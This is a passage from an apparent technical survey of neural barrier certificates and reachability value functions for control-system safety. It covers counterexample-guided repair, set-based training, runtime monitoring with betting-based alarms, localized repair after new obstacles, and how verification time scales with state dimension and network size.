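| Two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | 0.033 | 9.4% | 12.9% | 7.4% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 0.054 | 24.7% | 37.9% | unknown |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.158 | 7.1% | 12.4% | unknown |

ConDR needs a smaller shift than DeepReach on every system, so it excludes less of the state space. But the remaining 1% of the domain can contain violations of any size.

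In the braking-car example, if the flaw above 19 m/s again occurs only when three constant quantities each fall within a particular tenth of their range, it affects 0.005% of all states. About ten of the 200,000 samples would then hit it. Because the procedure disregards the 1,863 largest violations, it would ignore these samples, set δ to zero and leave the candidate unshifted, even though the candidate is up to 2 m too high.

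*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), a paper on low-precision networks that proves a similar comparison theorem, states that "Sampled residuals are only diagnostics". A solver or bound propagation could in principle check ConDR's remaining inequality at every state, but ConDR's networks are much larger than the one dReal checked for CARe. They have three layers of 512 sine neurons, while CARe's had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons.

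### The price of caution

A function that never overestimates safety can still be useless, so researchers also measure how much of the true safe set it recovers. Jang and Xiao include a deliberately trivial subsolution in their comparison. Like d − 20τ, it assumes that the vehicle heads for the nearest obstacle at full speed. It never caused a collision, but for a steered car it recovered 69% of the safe set in scenes with one obstacle and only 16% in large scenes with 36 obstacles.

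Their own method trains one network for many obstacle layouts. It maximises the average of W and adds a penalty wherever q falls below a small margin, so the set it declares safe grows as far as the inequality allows. In an ablation study, this network missed 0.9% of the safe set. A version trained on the equation alone missed slightly less, 0.7%, but declared some unsafe states safe. Raising the margin from 0.002 to 0.02 reduced the missed share from 2.4% to 0.9%, although one would expect a larger margin to shrink the set. The penalty's automatically adjusted weight also settled much lower, which suggests that the larger margin made training easier.

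The method misses more of the safe set in crowded scenes, because the network accepts at most six obstacles at a time and the program merges any others into larger ones. For a quadrotor with ten state variables among dense obstacles, the method recovered 79% of a reference safe set. Jang and Xiao do not claim formal soundness either, since they tested the inequality only empirically.

To test whether ConDR does more than a higher threshold would do for DeepReach, Givens and colleagues raised each method's threshold until it accepted at most 1% of the unsafe states. In the three-variable aircraft problem, ConDR then classified 8.8% of the state space as unsafe and DeepReach 9.0%. In the six-variable version, both classified 7.6% as unsafe. The two methods are therefore almost equally good with the right threshold, but finding it this way requires the exact solution. When that solution is unavailable,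 ConDR has the practical advantage of needing less correction.

Yang and colleagues' fully verified sets contained between 40% and 96% of the states from which their policy stays safe. The policy is fixed, so this measure does not count other starting states from which a better controller might keep the system safe. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) follows the same procedure and deliberately shrinks the set during pre-training to make verification easier. Too much shrinking can leave the set empty, because a function that is negative everywhere satisfies both of Yang and colleagues' conditions. They list an empty safe set among the ways their training can fail.

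## Repairing a certificate with counterexamples

A verifier that rejects a candidate certificate usually returns a state where one of the conditions fails. Researchers add this counterexample to the training data, retrain the network and run the verifier again. Yang and colleagues describe this loop as a widely used way to produce learned certificates with a proof. A similar approach works after deployment, when the system's own runs can show that a certificate is wrong.

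### Training and verifying in turn

Peruffo and colleagues write the loop as an exchange between a learner and a verifier:

1. Draw a small random sample of states and train the network on it until the loss stops falling.
2. Translate the network into a formula and ask the verifier for a state that violates any of the conditions.
3. If the verifier proves that there is no such state, stop. The network is now a certificate.
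4. Otherwise, add the counterexample and some states near it to the sample, continue training and return to step 2.

The learner can use any heuristic because the safety claim depends only on the verifier's final result. A spurious counterexample from dReal adds one more training sample, so it does no harm beyond the extra training.

The flawed braking candidate shows what one round does. Write it as

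h = d − v²/10 + c · max(0, v − 19), with c = 2,

and suppose that training can change only c. The solver returns the state d = 37.025, v = 19.5, where h is zero and falls at 10 per second under full braking. With α(h) = h and no extra margin, the derivative penalty at this state is 1 + 4.5c, which equals 10. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers c by 0.45, to 1.55.

At the counterexample, h is now −0.225, so the candidate no longer classifies the state as safe. The derivative penalty therefore no longer applies, and training has nothing left to correct. But the same flaw remains at the new boundary, which lies at 37.25 m for a speed of 19.5 m/s, where h still falls at 7.75 per second. The solver returns that state next, and successive repairs lower c to 1.10, 0.65, 0.20 and finally −0.25, where the sixth check succeeds.

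Adding a nearby state makes the repair much faster. The state one metre farther from the wall, at d = 38.025 and v = 19.5, has a penalty of 4.5c, which stays positive until c reaches zero. Retraining on this state removes the whole flaw in one round, and the second check succeeds.

Peruffo and colleagues sample random points around each counterexample and move each point along the gradient towards a larger violation. Getting more counterexamples from the solver would take a separate query for each one, whereas computing the gradient takes almost no time.

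### Proofs, failed proofs and attacks

Given enough time, a complete verifier, such as Z3 for polynomial formulas, returns either a proof or a real counterexample. Many faster verifiers are sound but incomplete, so their proofs are correct, but failing to find a proof does not refute the candidate. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* uses an incomplete verifier that splits the state space into boxes down to a minimum size. The learner then draws additional training data from the boxes that remain unproved, although some of them may contain no violation.

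An attack searches for violations by random sampling or by following gradients. It is fast, but if the loop stops when an attack finds nothing, the certificate has only passed a sampled check.

Attacks also become less effective as the repair progresses. In the car example, simulated drives from a thousand random states miss the original flaw 37% of the time. Once c has fallen to 0.20, false safe states fill 0.01% of the box, and the same test misses them 90% of the time. A repair loop that relied on this test would probably stop while the candidate still labeled as safe some states where a crash is unavoidable.

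Yang and colleagues combine a gradient attack with an exact verifier. The verifier returns only one counterexample per call, and they report that verifying even a relatively small network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours. A freshly trained network has many counterexamples, so they use the attack to remove these in batches before the first call to the verifier.

### Why the loop may never end

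Peruffo and colleagues do not claim that the loop always terminates. A continuous state space has infinitely many possible counterexamples, and each repair may remove only a few of them.

A repair can also create new violations. A network's outputs all depend on the same weights, so a correction at one state changes h at others. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification* describes a deadlock in which improvements at some training states cause violations at others. One cause is that early in training, the control chosen using the candidate's own gradient is often wrong. The remedy is to train a second network that estimates the value function and choose the control that leads to the highest estimated value one step ahead.

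Sometimes the network cannot represent any valid certificate. Suppose the car may start 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, which is safe because it needs only 40 m to stop. A linear candidate has the form h = d − kv + b. It rejects every state beyond the wall only if b is at most zero, and it then accepts the starting state only if k is at most 2.25. But under full braking h changes at the rate 5k − v, so at 20 m/s it falls by at least 8.75 per second. No choice of k and b satisfies all the conditions, so the loop would produce counterexamples forever.

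The problem may be the controller rather than the certificate. If the controller brakes too gently to stop in time from some permitted starting state, no valid certificate exists for it, however large the network. A simulated crash from such a state shows that the controller is unsafe. Counterexamples to the barrier conditions are not enough to show this, because they also occur when the controller is safe and only the candidate certificate is wrong.

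The loop must end if every retrained candidate is required to satisfy the conditions by a margin m at all stored states and to keep the Lipschitz constant of the conditions at or below L. No violation can then lie within a distance m/L of a stored state, so each new counterexample is at least that far from all earlier ones. A bounded region has room for only finitely many such states, so the loop ends either with a proof or with a training run that cannot fit the data. But the maximum number of rounds is comparable to the number of points in a Lipschitz grid, so it grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

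### Repairs that shrink the safe set

The repair loop can also produce a certificate that is valid but of little use. Training can often satisfy the conditions at a counterexample by classifying that state as unsafe, and the surrounding states tend to be classified the same way.

In the car example, suppose c stays at 2 and training can change only the coefficient of v². Raising that coefficient from 0.1 to about 0.153 makes the candidate valid. But at 15 m/s the candidate then requires 34.3 m, although the car needs only 22.5 m, and within the 50 m box it rejects every state above 18.1 m/s. This repair removes a flaw that covered 0.1% of the box but loses 18% of the true safe set.

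Yang and colleagues found that the safe set shrank to nothing in some of their experiments. Their remedy, entering state regularisation, relies on the fact that adding a state to an invariant set keeps the set invariant if the state is not itself unsafe and the policy moves it into the set in one step. The training program searches for such states and penalises the network for giving them a negative value. This would help in the car example, because full braking carries many of the wrongly rejected states back into the set almost at once.

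Yang and colleagues also changed how the attack searches for violations. A violation of invariance is a state inside the declared set from which the policy leaves the set in one step, so all violations lie close to the boundary. A standard gradient search keeps crossing the boundary and then has to shorten its step until it is back inside. Boundary-guided backtracking turns the search direction towards the boundary's tangent plane, so the search can take longer steps along the boundary. With these methods and a third that speeds up verification, they obtained verified value functions for all nine tasks in their benchmark.

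### How much counterexamples help

Peruffo and colleagues solved all eight of their benchmarks, which have two to eight state variables, in at most eight rounds. In 100 repeated runs per benchmark, seven took the same number of rounds every time, either one or two. The other, a system that switches between two sets of equations, took between one and ten rounds.

Peruffo and colleagues started with 500 or 1,000 random states. For the benchmark in which an aircraft must avoid a tree, they needed 500 states and 20 seconds, while Zhao and colleagues had used about 2.1 million training states and over 50 minutes of training. Peruffo and colleagues attribute the gap to starting with a small sample and adding counterexamples. But on this benchmark and one other, their first candidate passed the check, so they added no counterexamples. The savings there must have come from the smaller sample, the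 network design or the loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly in *SEEV*. They trained ReLU barrier functions with and without counterexamples, for one system with two state variables and one with eight. They used four network sizes per system and three random seeds per size, and stopped each run after 50 passes through the data. Of the 24 runs with counterexamples, 12 produced a verified certificate, compared with one of the 24 without. This is good evidence that counterexamples help, although half of the runs that used them still failed, including all three for one network size on the larger system.

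### Training networks that are easier to check

The time for each round depends heavily on how many of the network's linear pieces the boundary passes through. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a loss term to reduce this number. The program selects the training states where h is close to zero and groups them into clusters. Within each cluster, it penalises differences in which neurons the states turn on. The loss uses a smooth S-shaped curve in place of the on-off switch, which has no useful gradient.

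For one spacecraft approaching another, a system with six state variables, the test used a network with four layers of eight units. The boundary crossed 6,371 pieces without this term and 627 at its strongest setting, and the declared set covered the same share of the safe region in both cases. For a wider network, with two layers of 16 units, verification timed out without the term. With it, the count was 204,175 pieces at the weakest setting and 13,930 at the strongest.

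Reducing the number of pieces can lower coverage. For the aircraft, one network went from 40 pieces to 13 but lost about 6% of its coverage. The smooth curve also can't be too steep. With the steepest version Zhang and colleagues tried, only one of three runs succeeded, because the gradients became so large that training broke down.

Yang and colleagues use a similar penalty, activation pattern alignment, before the attack and verification stages. It makes neighbouring states share on-off patterns. They apply it to the value network and the learned dynamics model because their verifier has to encode both.

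### Making zero loss a proof

The loops described so far train on individual states and leave the states between them to the verifier. Another approach trains on whole sets of states, as Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, do for systems with a fixed controller. In the sign convention used here, their loss adds up three kinds of shortfall:

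- how far the guaranteed lower bound on h over the starting states falls below zero;
- how far the guaranteed upper bound on h over the unsafe states exceeds a small negative number;
- for each small region that might contain part of the boundary, how far the guaranteed lower bound on dh/dt falls below a small positive number.

As in *Training with Hard Constraints*, a loss of zero is a proof, so no separate verification is needed. The boundary, where h is zero, moves whenever the weights change, so the program has to find and cover it again at every training step. It does this by splitting the state space and discarding the parts where h cannot be zero.

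The bounds are functions of the weights, so gradient descent can improve them directly. But if the bounds are loose, the loss can stay above zero even when the network is already valid. This would happen with the two-neuron car network, whose interval bounds were too loose to prove that h is positive. Kranzlmüller and colleagues use zonotopes, shapes with paired parallel faces, which give tighter bounds than intervals because they record how quantities vary together.

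The new method succeeded in all 130 test runs, which covered 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables and ten random starting networks for each. Its average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. Fossil, which uses the counterexample loop, succeeded in only seven of ten runs on a benchmark with six state variables and eight of ten on one with eight. Fossil was faster on four of the 13 benchmarks, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19.

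These success rates depend on the choice of network. For eight of the benchmarks, including every one with more than three state variables, the network was a single linear layer. The certificate is then a linear function with a flat boundary, so its gradient is constant and the bounds are easy to compute. The networks with hidden layers had only five to ten neurons per layer and were used for systems with two or three state variables.

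Kranzlmüller and colleagues also chose the settings separately for each benchmark. When they varied the network and the way of covering the boundary on three of the benchmarks, all ten runs succeeded in only six of the 36 combinations, and all ten failed in another ten combinations. Set-based training removes the need for a separate verifier, but it may never reach zero loss.

### Checking the certificate during operation

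Even a proved certificate can fail after deployment, because the proof covers only the model. A runtime monitor tests the certificate's conditions on the states that the system visits. If the motion is predictable, one clear violation is enough to show that the certificate has failed. For example, on the wet road that limits the car's braking to 4 m/s², the value of the dry-road certificate falls at 4 per second under full braking from 20 m/s, instead of staying constant.

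Such an alarm can be correct but too late. A switching filter starts braking 40 m from the wall, and the monitor detects the discrepancy only after braking begins. The car now needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

If the system is subject to random disturbances, one unexpected change proves little. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this case. The barrier function B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and must not increase on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B.

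The monitor places imaginary bets that B will rise. It starts with a wealth of M = 1 and updates it at every step:

M ← M × (1 + λ × (next B − current B)).

The monitor has to choose the stake λ before it sees the next state, and λ may not exceed 1 divided by the current B, so its wealth M never becomes negative. If B does not rise on average, no betting strategy has a positive expected gain, and by Ville's inequality the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth has grown 20-fold. The probability of a false alarm is then at most 5% over the whole run, even though the monitor checks after every step.

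The monitor sets its stake by dividing a weighted sum of recent changes in B by a weighted sum of their squares, with less weight on older changes. If B has mostly been falling, it doesn't bet. Adjusting the stake matters when B rises and falls repeatedly. Suppose B falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and climbs back in each cycle, and the monitor bets the maximum on the way up and nothing on the way down. Its wealth then grows fourfold per cycle and passes 20 in the third. A simpler monitor that compares B with its starting value would show no overall change.

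Because the stake is limited, the monitor can also miss a steady drift into danger. While B only rises, the wealth can grow no faster than B. If B climbs from 0.1 to 1, where the system may leave the safe set, the wealth reaches at most 10, which is too little to raise an alarm at the 5% level. This is consistent with the certificate's guarantee, because a valid certificate with a starting value of 0.1 allows up to 10% of runs to leave the safe set.

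### What the monitor detected

Cao and colleagues simulated a million runs per system, a thousand from each of a thousand starting states, with α = 5%. Their default threshold starts at about 1,100, to avoid alarms over brief early disturbances, and falls to 20 by the last of 400 steps. On two systems with valid certificates, the highest false-alarm rate for any starting state was only 0.1%.

They then invalidated one of these certificates by adding a random push to the system from step 100 onward. The alarm rate rose above 5% for 80% of the starting states, compared with 18% for the simpler monitor. In all, 47% of the runs raised an alarm, yet none of them left the safe set. An alarm is therefore evidence that the barrier condition has failed, but the system may still be safe.

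On another system, the certificate was wrong from the start, and 43% of runs left the safe set. Stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 23%, so about half of the exits happened before there was enough evidence to raise an alarm. Retraining the certificate and controller on the collected runs reduced the rate to 0.04%, with no alarms from the same starting states. The retrained certificate passed this sampled check but was not proved valid.

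The most realistic test used π0.5, a pre-trained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The arm had to stay inside a box-shaped workspace while it opened a drawer or moved a bowl or a bottle. Cao and colleagues introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant sideways force. Without intervention, the arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With an alarm that triggered an emergency stop, it left in 19. In some of these, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, too soon for the monitor to react.

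For this test they chose α = 10% and a threshold that starts low and rises, which favours early alarms. The rising threshold weakens the guarantee, allowing a false-alarm probability of up to 27% over a 300-step run, although no fault-free run raised an alarm. A constant threshold keeps the limit at 10%, but 22% of faulty runs then left the workspace, compared with 11% under the rising threshold.

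The probability that a certificate is wrong after an alarm at α = 5% depends partly on how likely it was to be wrong beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%. The 5% limit on false alarms applies to each run separately, so a thousand runs with a valid certificate could produce up to 50 false alarms on average. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing α among the runs if this is a problem, but the monitor then needs more evidence to raise an alarm in each run. The absence of an alarm doesn't establish that the certificate is valid, because the monitor gets no data about states the system has not visited.

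### Repairing only the area around a new obstacle

Sometimes the change is known and confined to one place, such as a new obstacle in a mine that a vehicle crosses every day. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, keep the old certificate and controller everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. Inside the box, the program tries three repairs in order of increasing effort:

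1. Keep the controller and all but the last layer of an existing certificate network, and recompute the last layer's weights.
2. Adjust the controller as well, and recompute the last layer after each adjustment.
3. Train a new controller and certificate for the box.

The last-layer repair is fast because the network's output is a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs. With the controller fixed, each barrier condition at a given state is a linear inequality in those weights. The program imposes these inequalities at grid points, adding margins based on Lipschitz constants so that the conditions also hold at all states in between. Linear programming then finds suitable weights or shows that none exist within the allowed range. If none exist, the total remaining violation is the loss used to adjust the controller.

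Separate valid certificates for the inside and outside of the box do not prove the whole system safe, because one could accept a state that the other rejects. The program therefore computes which states can enter or leave the box in one step. It then proves that every crossing from a state that one certificate accepts leads to a state that the other accepts.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four simulated systems. The times in seconds for the first and third obstacles were:

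| System | Original certificate | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, third obstacle | Full retraining, first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 617 | 68 | 14 | 1,516 |
| B2 | 685 | 50 | 11 | 1,310 |
| Mountain Car | 796 | 322 | 29 | 1,114 |
| Pendulum | 1,260 | 932 | 86 | failed within 7,200 |

All the repairs succeeded, while full retraining did not succeed within two hours on any system from the second obstacle onward. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's. Lv and colleagues report an average speed-up of 17.3 times where retraining succeeded, but this is the mean of only three ratios, which range from 3.5 to 26. On Mountain Car and the pendulum, the first obstacle required new training inside the box, and later repairs were faster because they could reuse the resulting local certificate. A car at 20 m/s travels 220 m during even an 11-second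 repair, so a vehicle that has just detected an obstacle needs another way to stay safe until the repair is finished.

The simpler repairs can also fail when the box is too small or too large. At 60% of the default size, the last-layer and controller repairs failed on both systems for which Lv and colleagues give detailed results. This may be for the same reason that a braking car can fail to stop in time. If the box begins 30 m before a new wall, a car that enters it at 20 m/s can no longer stop, so no local certificate can accept that state. At 140% of the default size, the simpler repairs failed again and the program had to train a new controller and certificate, which took 403 seconds for one system and 863 seconds for the other.

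A shield, which works like a safety filter, is the alternative to repair. In 200 runs of B1 with three new obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times and used 573 seconds of computing time, compared with 96 seconds for the repairs. The repaired system avoided failure in every run, and the shielded system did so in 97% of runs. With one obstacle, the repair takes less total computing time than the shield only after about 50 runs on B1 and 100 on B2, so a shield is the better choice for an obstacle that will soon be gone.

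## State dimensions and network sizes at which proofs succeed

With two state variables, verifiers have handled certificates of about 1,000 neurons. In the experiments below, the largest networks have 128 neurons for four state variables, 96 for six and 64 for eight. But dimension and neuron count are a poor guide to how hard a new proof would be. For one aircraft model, checking a 128-neuron network took three minutes with one layer and more than three hours with two. Several of the systems with six or eight state variables are also much easier than their dimension suggests.

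### The largest proofs

Each time in the table is for checking a finished network. The times were measured on different computers, so only large differences mean much. Numbers joined by hyphens are the neuron counts of successive hidden layers. "Pieces" means finding and checking the linear pieces that the boundary crosses, and "bounds" means linear bound propagation. "Passed" marks results from the two programs of Zhang and colleagues, which found no violation. Where a program relies on a nonlinear optimiser, its result is a proof only if the optimiser reached the global minimum.

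| System | State variables | Dynamics | Network | Method | Time | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | polynomial | ReLU, 20 | Z3 | over 3 h | no answer | Zhang and colleagues, *Exact Verification* |
| Darboux | 2 | polynomial | ReLU, 32 | dReal | 1.3 s | proved | same |
| Darboux | 2 | polynomial | ReLU, 64 | dReal | over 3 h | no answer | same |
| Darboux | 2 | polynomial | ReLU, 1,024 | pieces | 108 s | passed | same |
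| Darboux | 2 | polynomial | ReLU, 512-512 | pieces | 620 s | passed | same |
| Darboux | 2 | polynomial | ReLU, 512-512 | pieces | 3.3 s | passed | Zhang and colleagues, *SEEV* |
| Point with controlled acceleration | 2, plus time | linear | sine, 16 | dReal | 23 min | error at most 0.30 | Solanki and colleagues |
| Benchmark without control | 2 or 3 | nonlinear | tanh, 64-64 | dReal | 635 s | proved | Vertovec and colleagues |
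| The same benchmark | 2 or 3 | nonlinear | tanh, 64-64 | bounds | 1.7 s | proved | same |
| Another without control | 2 or 3 | nonlinear | tanh, 128-256-128 | bounds | 145 s | proved | same |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | nonlinear | tanh, 64-64 | bounds | 2,147 s | proved | same |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | nonlinear | ReLU, 64-64 | pieces | 11,749 s | passed | Zhang and colleagues, *Exact Verification* |
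| Complex | 3 | nonlinear | ReLU, 96-96 | pieces, dReal | 19,686 s | proved | Ren and colleagues |
| Linear4d | 4 | linear | ReLU, 48 | pieces | 9,993 s | proved | same |
| Decay | 6 | nonlinear | ReLU, 20 | pieces, dReal | 19,842 s | proved | same |
| Spacecraft | 6 | linear | ReLU, 32-32-32 | pieces | 13,906 s | passed | Zhang and colleagues, *Exact Verification* |
| Spacecraft | 6 | linear | ReLU, 8-8-8-8 | pieces | 60 s | passed | Zhang and colleagues, *SEEV* |
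| Eighth-order equation | 8 | linear | ReLU, 16 | pieces | 35 s | passed | Zhang and colleagues, *Exact Verification* |
| Eighth-order equation | 8 | linear | ReLU, 16-16-16-16 | pieces | 22 s | passed | Zhang and colleagues, *SEEV* |

SMT solvers fail on fairly small networks, but not at a fixed number of neurons. On the Darboux system, a standard polynomial benchmark, Z3 gave no answer within three hours for a single layer of 20 ReLU neurons but took only 16 seconds for two layers of ten. dReal succeeded on a single layer of 32 but not one of 64, and on two layers of ten but not two of 16. It did better with tanh neurons. Vertovec and colleagues ran dReal and their own program, which uses linear bounds, on the same networks with two layers of 64. dReal verified two of them, in 635 and 1,820 seconds, while their program took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. dReal ran out of time on another network of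 that size and on the one with 512 neurons.

A timeout also doesn't always mean that a proof is hard. Zhang and colleagues list more than six hours for dReal on the aircraft network with 32 neurons, but they also report that dReal found a counterexample for a certificate of that size. The solvers could not handle the spacecraft system because they need an explicit formula for the controller, and the spacecraft's controller solves an optimisation problem at each step.

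Reachability value functions have fewer published timings. Yang and colleagues chose mixed-integer programming for the nine tasks in their benchmark, Cersyve-9, because more advanced network verifiers are slower on small networks with few inputs. Even so, a check with four state variables could take more than two hours.

Before that work, according to Yang and colleagues, most methods for producing verified certificates handled fewer than four state variables or a special class of linear-looking equations, described below. They name two exceptions, from 2019 and 2021, which produced neural Lyapunov functions for a humanoid robot and a quadrotor with six state variables each. Training took hours, and the proved regions were small. Wei and colleagues have since raised the number of state variables to eight with their 9.5-hour proof for a robot arm.

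The set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues handled systems with up to nine state variables, the most among the general-purpose neural methods here, but it used only linear certificates for systems with more than three.

### The number of pieces on the boundary

For ReLU networks, the computation required depends heavily on how many linear pieces the boundary crosses. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on networks with one layer of 32 neurons, the boundary crossed 48 pieces with two state variables, 168 with three and 1,204 with four. The total time rose from 3.9 to 5.3 to 88 seconds. The systems also differ in other ways, but the trend is consistent with the maximum number of pieces for such a layer, which rises with dimension and reaches 41,449 with four state variables.

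Wider layers also increase the number of boundary pieces and the time needed to check them. For the aircraft, going from 32 to 128 neurons in one layer raised the number of pieces from 436 to 5,695 and the time from 7 to 185 seconds. For the spacecraft, Zhang and colleagues used networks with three layers of equal width. With 8 neurons per layer, the boundary crossed 270 pieces and the check took 89 seconds. With 16, it crossed 32,937 pieces and the check took 29 minutes. With 32, it crossed 207,405 pieces and the check took nearly four hours.

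The time needed to find the pieces that the boundary crosses can grow much faster than their number. When Ren and colleagues widened the network from 32 to 48 neurons for their linear system with four state variables, the boundary crossed seven times as many pieces, but finding them took 124 times as long.

Few boundaries cross close to the maximum number of pieces that geometry allows. A layer of 16 neurons can divide eight-dimensional space into 39,203 pieces, but the boundary of the eight-variable certificate that took 35 seconds crossed 37. Training greatly affects this number. The 2023 Darboux network with two layers of 512 neurons had 1,150 boundary pieces, while the network of the same size in *SEEV* had 15.

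A tanh network has no linear pieces, so the relevant count is the number of regions into which the verifier has to split the state space. Dimension and width affect verification time differently. The 512-neuron network needed 9,142 regions, fewer than the 25,446 for one of the 128-neuron networks, but each region took about 16 times as long to check. The cart and pole, with four state variables and a 128-neuron network, needed three million regions, though each was quick to check.

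### Finding the pieces

A verifier also spends time on combinations of active units that never occur. The 2023 program of Zhang and colleagues, which covers the state space with boxes, took 620 seconds on the Darboux network with 1,150 boundary pieces and spent all but one second finding the pieces. It took 631 seconds on the network with only 15 pieces, so the number of pieces hardly mattered here, and most of the time must have gone into covering the state space and sorting out candidates. SEEV, which follows the boundary instead, checked the 15-piece network in 3.3 seconds.

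Additional layers increase the wasted work. The aircraft network with two layers of 64 neurons had 15% more boundary pieces than the one with a single layer of 128 (6,545 compared with 5,695), but checking it took 63 times as long. Interval bounds become looser with each layer, so more units appear able to switch than actually can. Zhang and colleagues suspect that tighter bounds would slow the growth in computation time.

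On the eighth-order system, the 2023 program checked a network with one layer of 16 neurons in 35 seconds, but did not finish within three hours on a network with two layers of eight. Zhang and colleagues attribute such timeouts to the need to cover an eight-dimensional space. SEEV checked the two-layer network in 0.54 seconds, so much of the apparent limit on dimension in 2023 came from the earlier program's search method.

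Checking the intersections between pieces takes less time than their possible number suggests, because SEEV rarely has to examine them in full. A simple test is often enough, such as showing that h rises on all the adjacent pieces when the control is zero. The intersections took no measurable time on the Darboux, aircraft and eighth-order systems. For the spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, they took 14 of the 60 seconds.

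### Nonlinear dynamics and limits on the control

The verifier finds the pieces without using the dynamics, which it needs only to check the certificate condition on each piece. For the linear system with a 48-neuron network, Ren and colleagues used linear programming to check invariance on 8,762 pieces in 5.9 seconds. For the nonlinear system with six state variables and a 20-neuron network, dReal took 725 seconds to check 7,087 pieces, about 150 times as long per piece.

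Even so, finding the pieces took 94% of the 5.5 hours for that nonlinear system. With a network of two eight-neuron layers on the same system, the boundary crossed only 687 pieces, and the checks took most of the six minutes. Checking nonlinear dynamics thus takes most of the time only when there are few pieces to find.

Limits on the control make verification harder because the verifier must show that the control can push hard enough, as well as in the right direction. Without limits, the problem can become almost trivial. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the control is unlimited and acts the same way in every state, the interior of every piece on which it affects h passes automatically. If the dynamics are also linear, checking the other pieces reduces to a linear program.

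A fast proof that assumes unlimited controls may establish very little about a real machine, as the braking car shows. The car's acceleration changes its speed in the same way at every state, and the flawed candidate d − v²/10 + 2 max(0, v − 19) depends on speed at every boundary state where the car is moving. With unlimited brakes, some deceleration would always keep the candidate's value from falling, so the candidate would pass.

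Control limits need not make the check require much computation if the dynamics are simple. For linear dynamics with a constant control effect, the best control on a given piece is the same at every state. The verifier then only has to solve another linear program, minimising a linear function over the piece's boundary. The spacecraft model is in this class because it is a linear approximation of relative motion in orbit.

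The equations for the cart and pole contain the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and the force on the cart cannot exceed 10 newtons. Vertovec and colleagues also checked the CBF inequality throughout the declared set instead of only on its boundary. By this measure their proof is probably the most demanding in the table, although the system has only four state variables. It took 36 minutes on an older consumer graphics card. The check covered a box that limits the speeds and lets the pole lean by at most 30 degrees, so the safety claim holds only while the speeds and angle stay within those limits.

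### Why dimension alone misleads

The eight state variables in the table are a single quantity and its first seven derivatives. A linear equation connects them, and its characteristic polynomial factors into (s + 1)²(s + 2)²(s + 3)²(s + 4)². Every solution therefore decays to zero, and textbook linear algebra gives invariant sets for the system without a neural network. Peruffo and colleagues had already certified an eight-variable system of this type with a linear function. Yang and colleagues treat such systems as special cases because a single scalar equation describes all the motion.

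The safety part of the benchmark may also be easy. Zhang and colleagues define the state space as a ball of radius 2 around the origin, but the nearest state they define as unsafe is 3.9 from the origin, so the state space would contain no unsafe states. Their certificates have thousands of boundary pieces, though, so the experiments presumably used a larger region.

The nonlinear system with six state variables, Decay, is also simpler than it looks. Each variable shrinks at a rate that depends on all the others:

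dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ (1 + x₁² + … + x₆²).

The factor in brackets is the same for all six variables, so every state moves in a straight line towards the origin. On a linear piece where h = w·x + b, a boundary state satisfies w·x = −b. Substituting this into the invariance condition gives

w·f(x) = b (1 + x₁² + … + x₆²) ≥ 0,

which holds exactly when b is not negative. One could therefore read the answer from the sign of one number per piece, without the 725 seconds of dReal queries. Ren and colleagues use the system to show that their method extends to higher dimensions. It does show this for finding the pieces, which took most of the time. As a test of checking difficult nonlinear dynamics, it is weak.

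A problem with more state variables is not always harder for the same program. The 2023 program of Zhang and colleagues completed the spacecraft network, which has six state variables and 96 neurons. When Ren and colleagues ran that program on their linear system with four state variables, it ran out of memory on a network with 48 neurons. The networks, regions and settings all differed, and together these differences evidently mattered more than the two extra dimensions.

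Proofs can reach much higher dimensions when the system has a special structure, as Alavi and colleagues showed with their monotone network of 13,659 state variables. Verifiers for image classifiers handle hundreds or thousands of inputs, but they usually prove only that small changes to one particular image leave its label unchanged. As Yang and colleagues note, a safety certificate must satisfy its conditions over the entire input space, which can be harder even with fewer inputs and a smaller network. Success on large image networks is therefore weak evidence that the same tools can certify a robot with ten state variables.

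### The gap to sampled checks

Sampled checks are routinely used at dimensions where these proofs no longer succeed. Lin and Bansal tested a three-car system with nine state variables, and Feng and colleagues and Givens and colleagues each tested a quadrotor with 13. The networks are also larger, with 1,536 neurons in ConDR.

Sampling and proof can take similar amounts of computation. The test of the three cars used 3.7 million simulated runs, and the proof for the cart and pole used 3.0 million regions. But only the number of regions grows with dimension. Three million regions in four dimensions correspond to about 42 divisions per axis. At the same resolution and speed, a proof would take about 43 days for six state variables and about 8,600 years for nine. These estimates are crude because the program splits some parts of the space much more finely than others. Even so, hardware a thousand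 times faster would still need more than eight years for nine dimensions, so a proof at that size requires better bounds, a simpler network or some structure in the system.

Part of the gap exists because a set can pass a sampled test even if it contains some unsafe states, which would rule out a proof. No verifier, however fast, could have proved Lin and Bansal's larger set safe, because it contained states known to lead to crashes.

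Despite this gap, the functions tested by sampling may be correct, and proofs above eight dimensions may be possible. Most of the published runs lasted less than six hours, whereas an engineer certifying an aircraft might accept weeks of computation. The change from the 2023 program to SEEV also shows that a better search can remove an apparent limit within a year. The high-dimensional problems tested by sampling are also not always difficult. The 40-dimensional system of Feng and colleagues, for example, splits into small parts.

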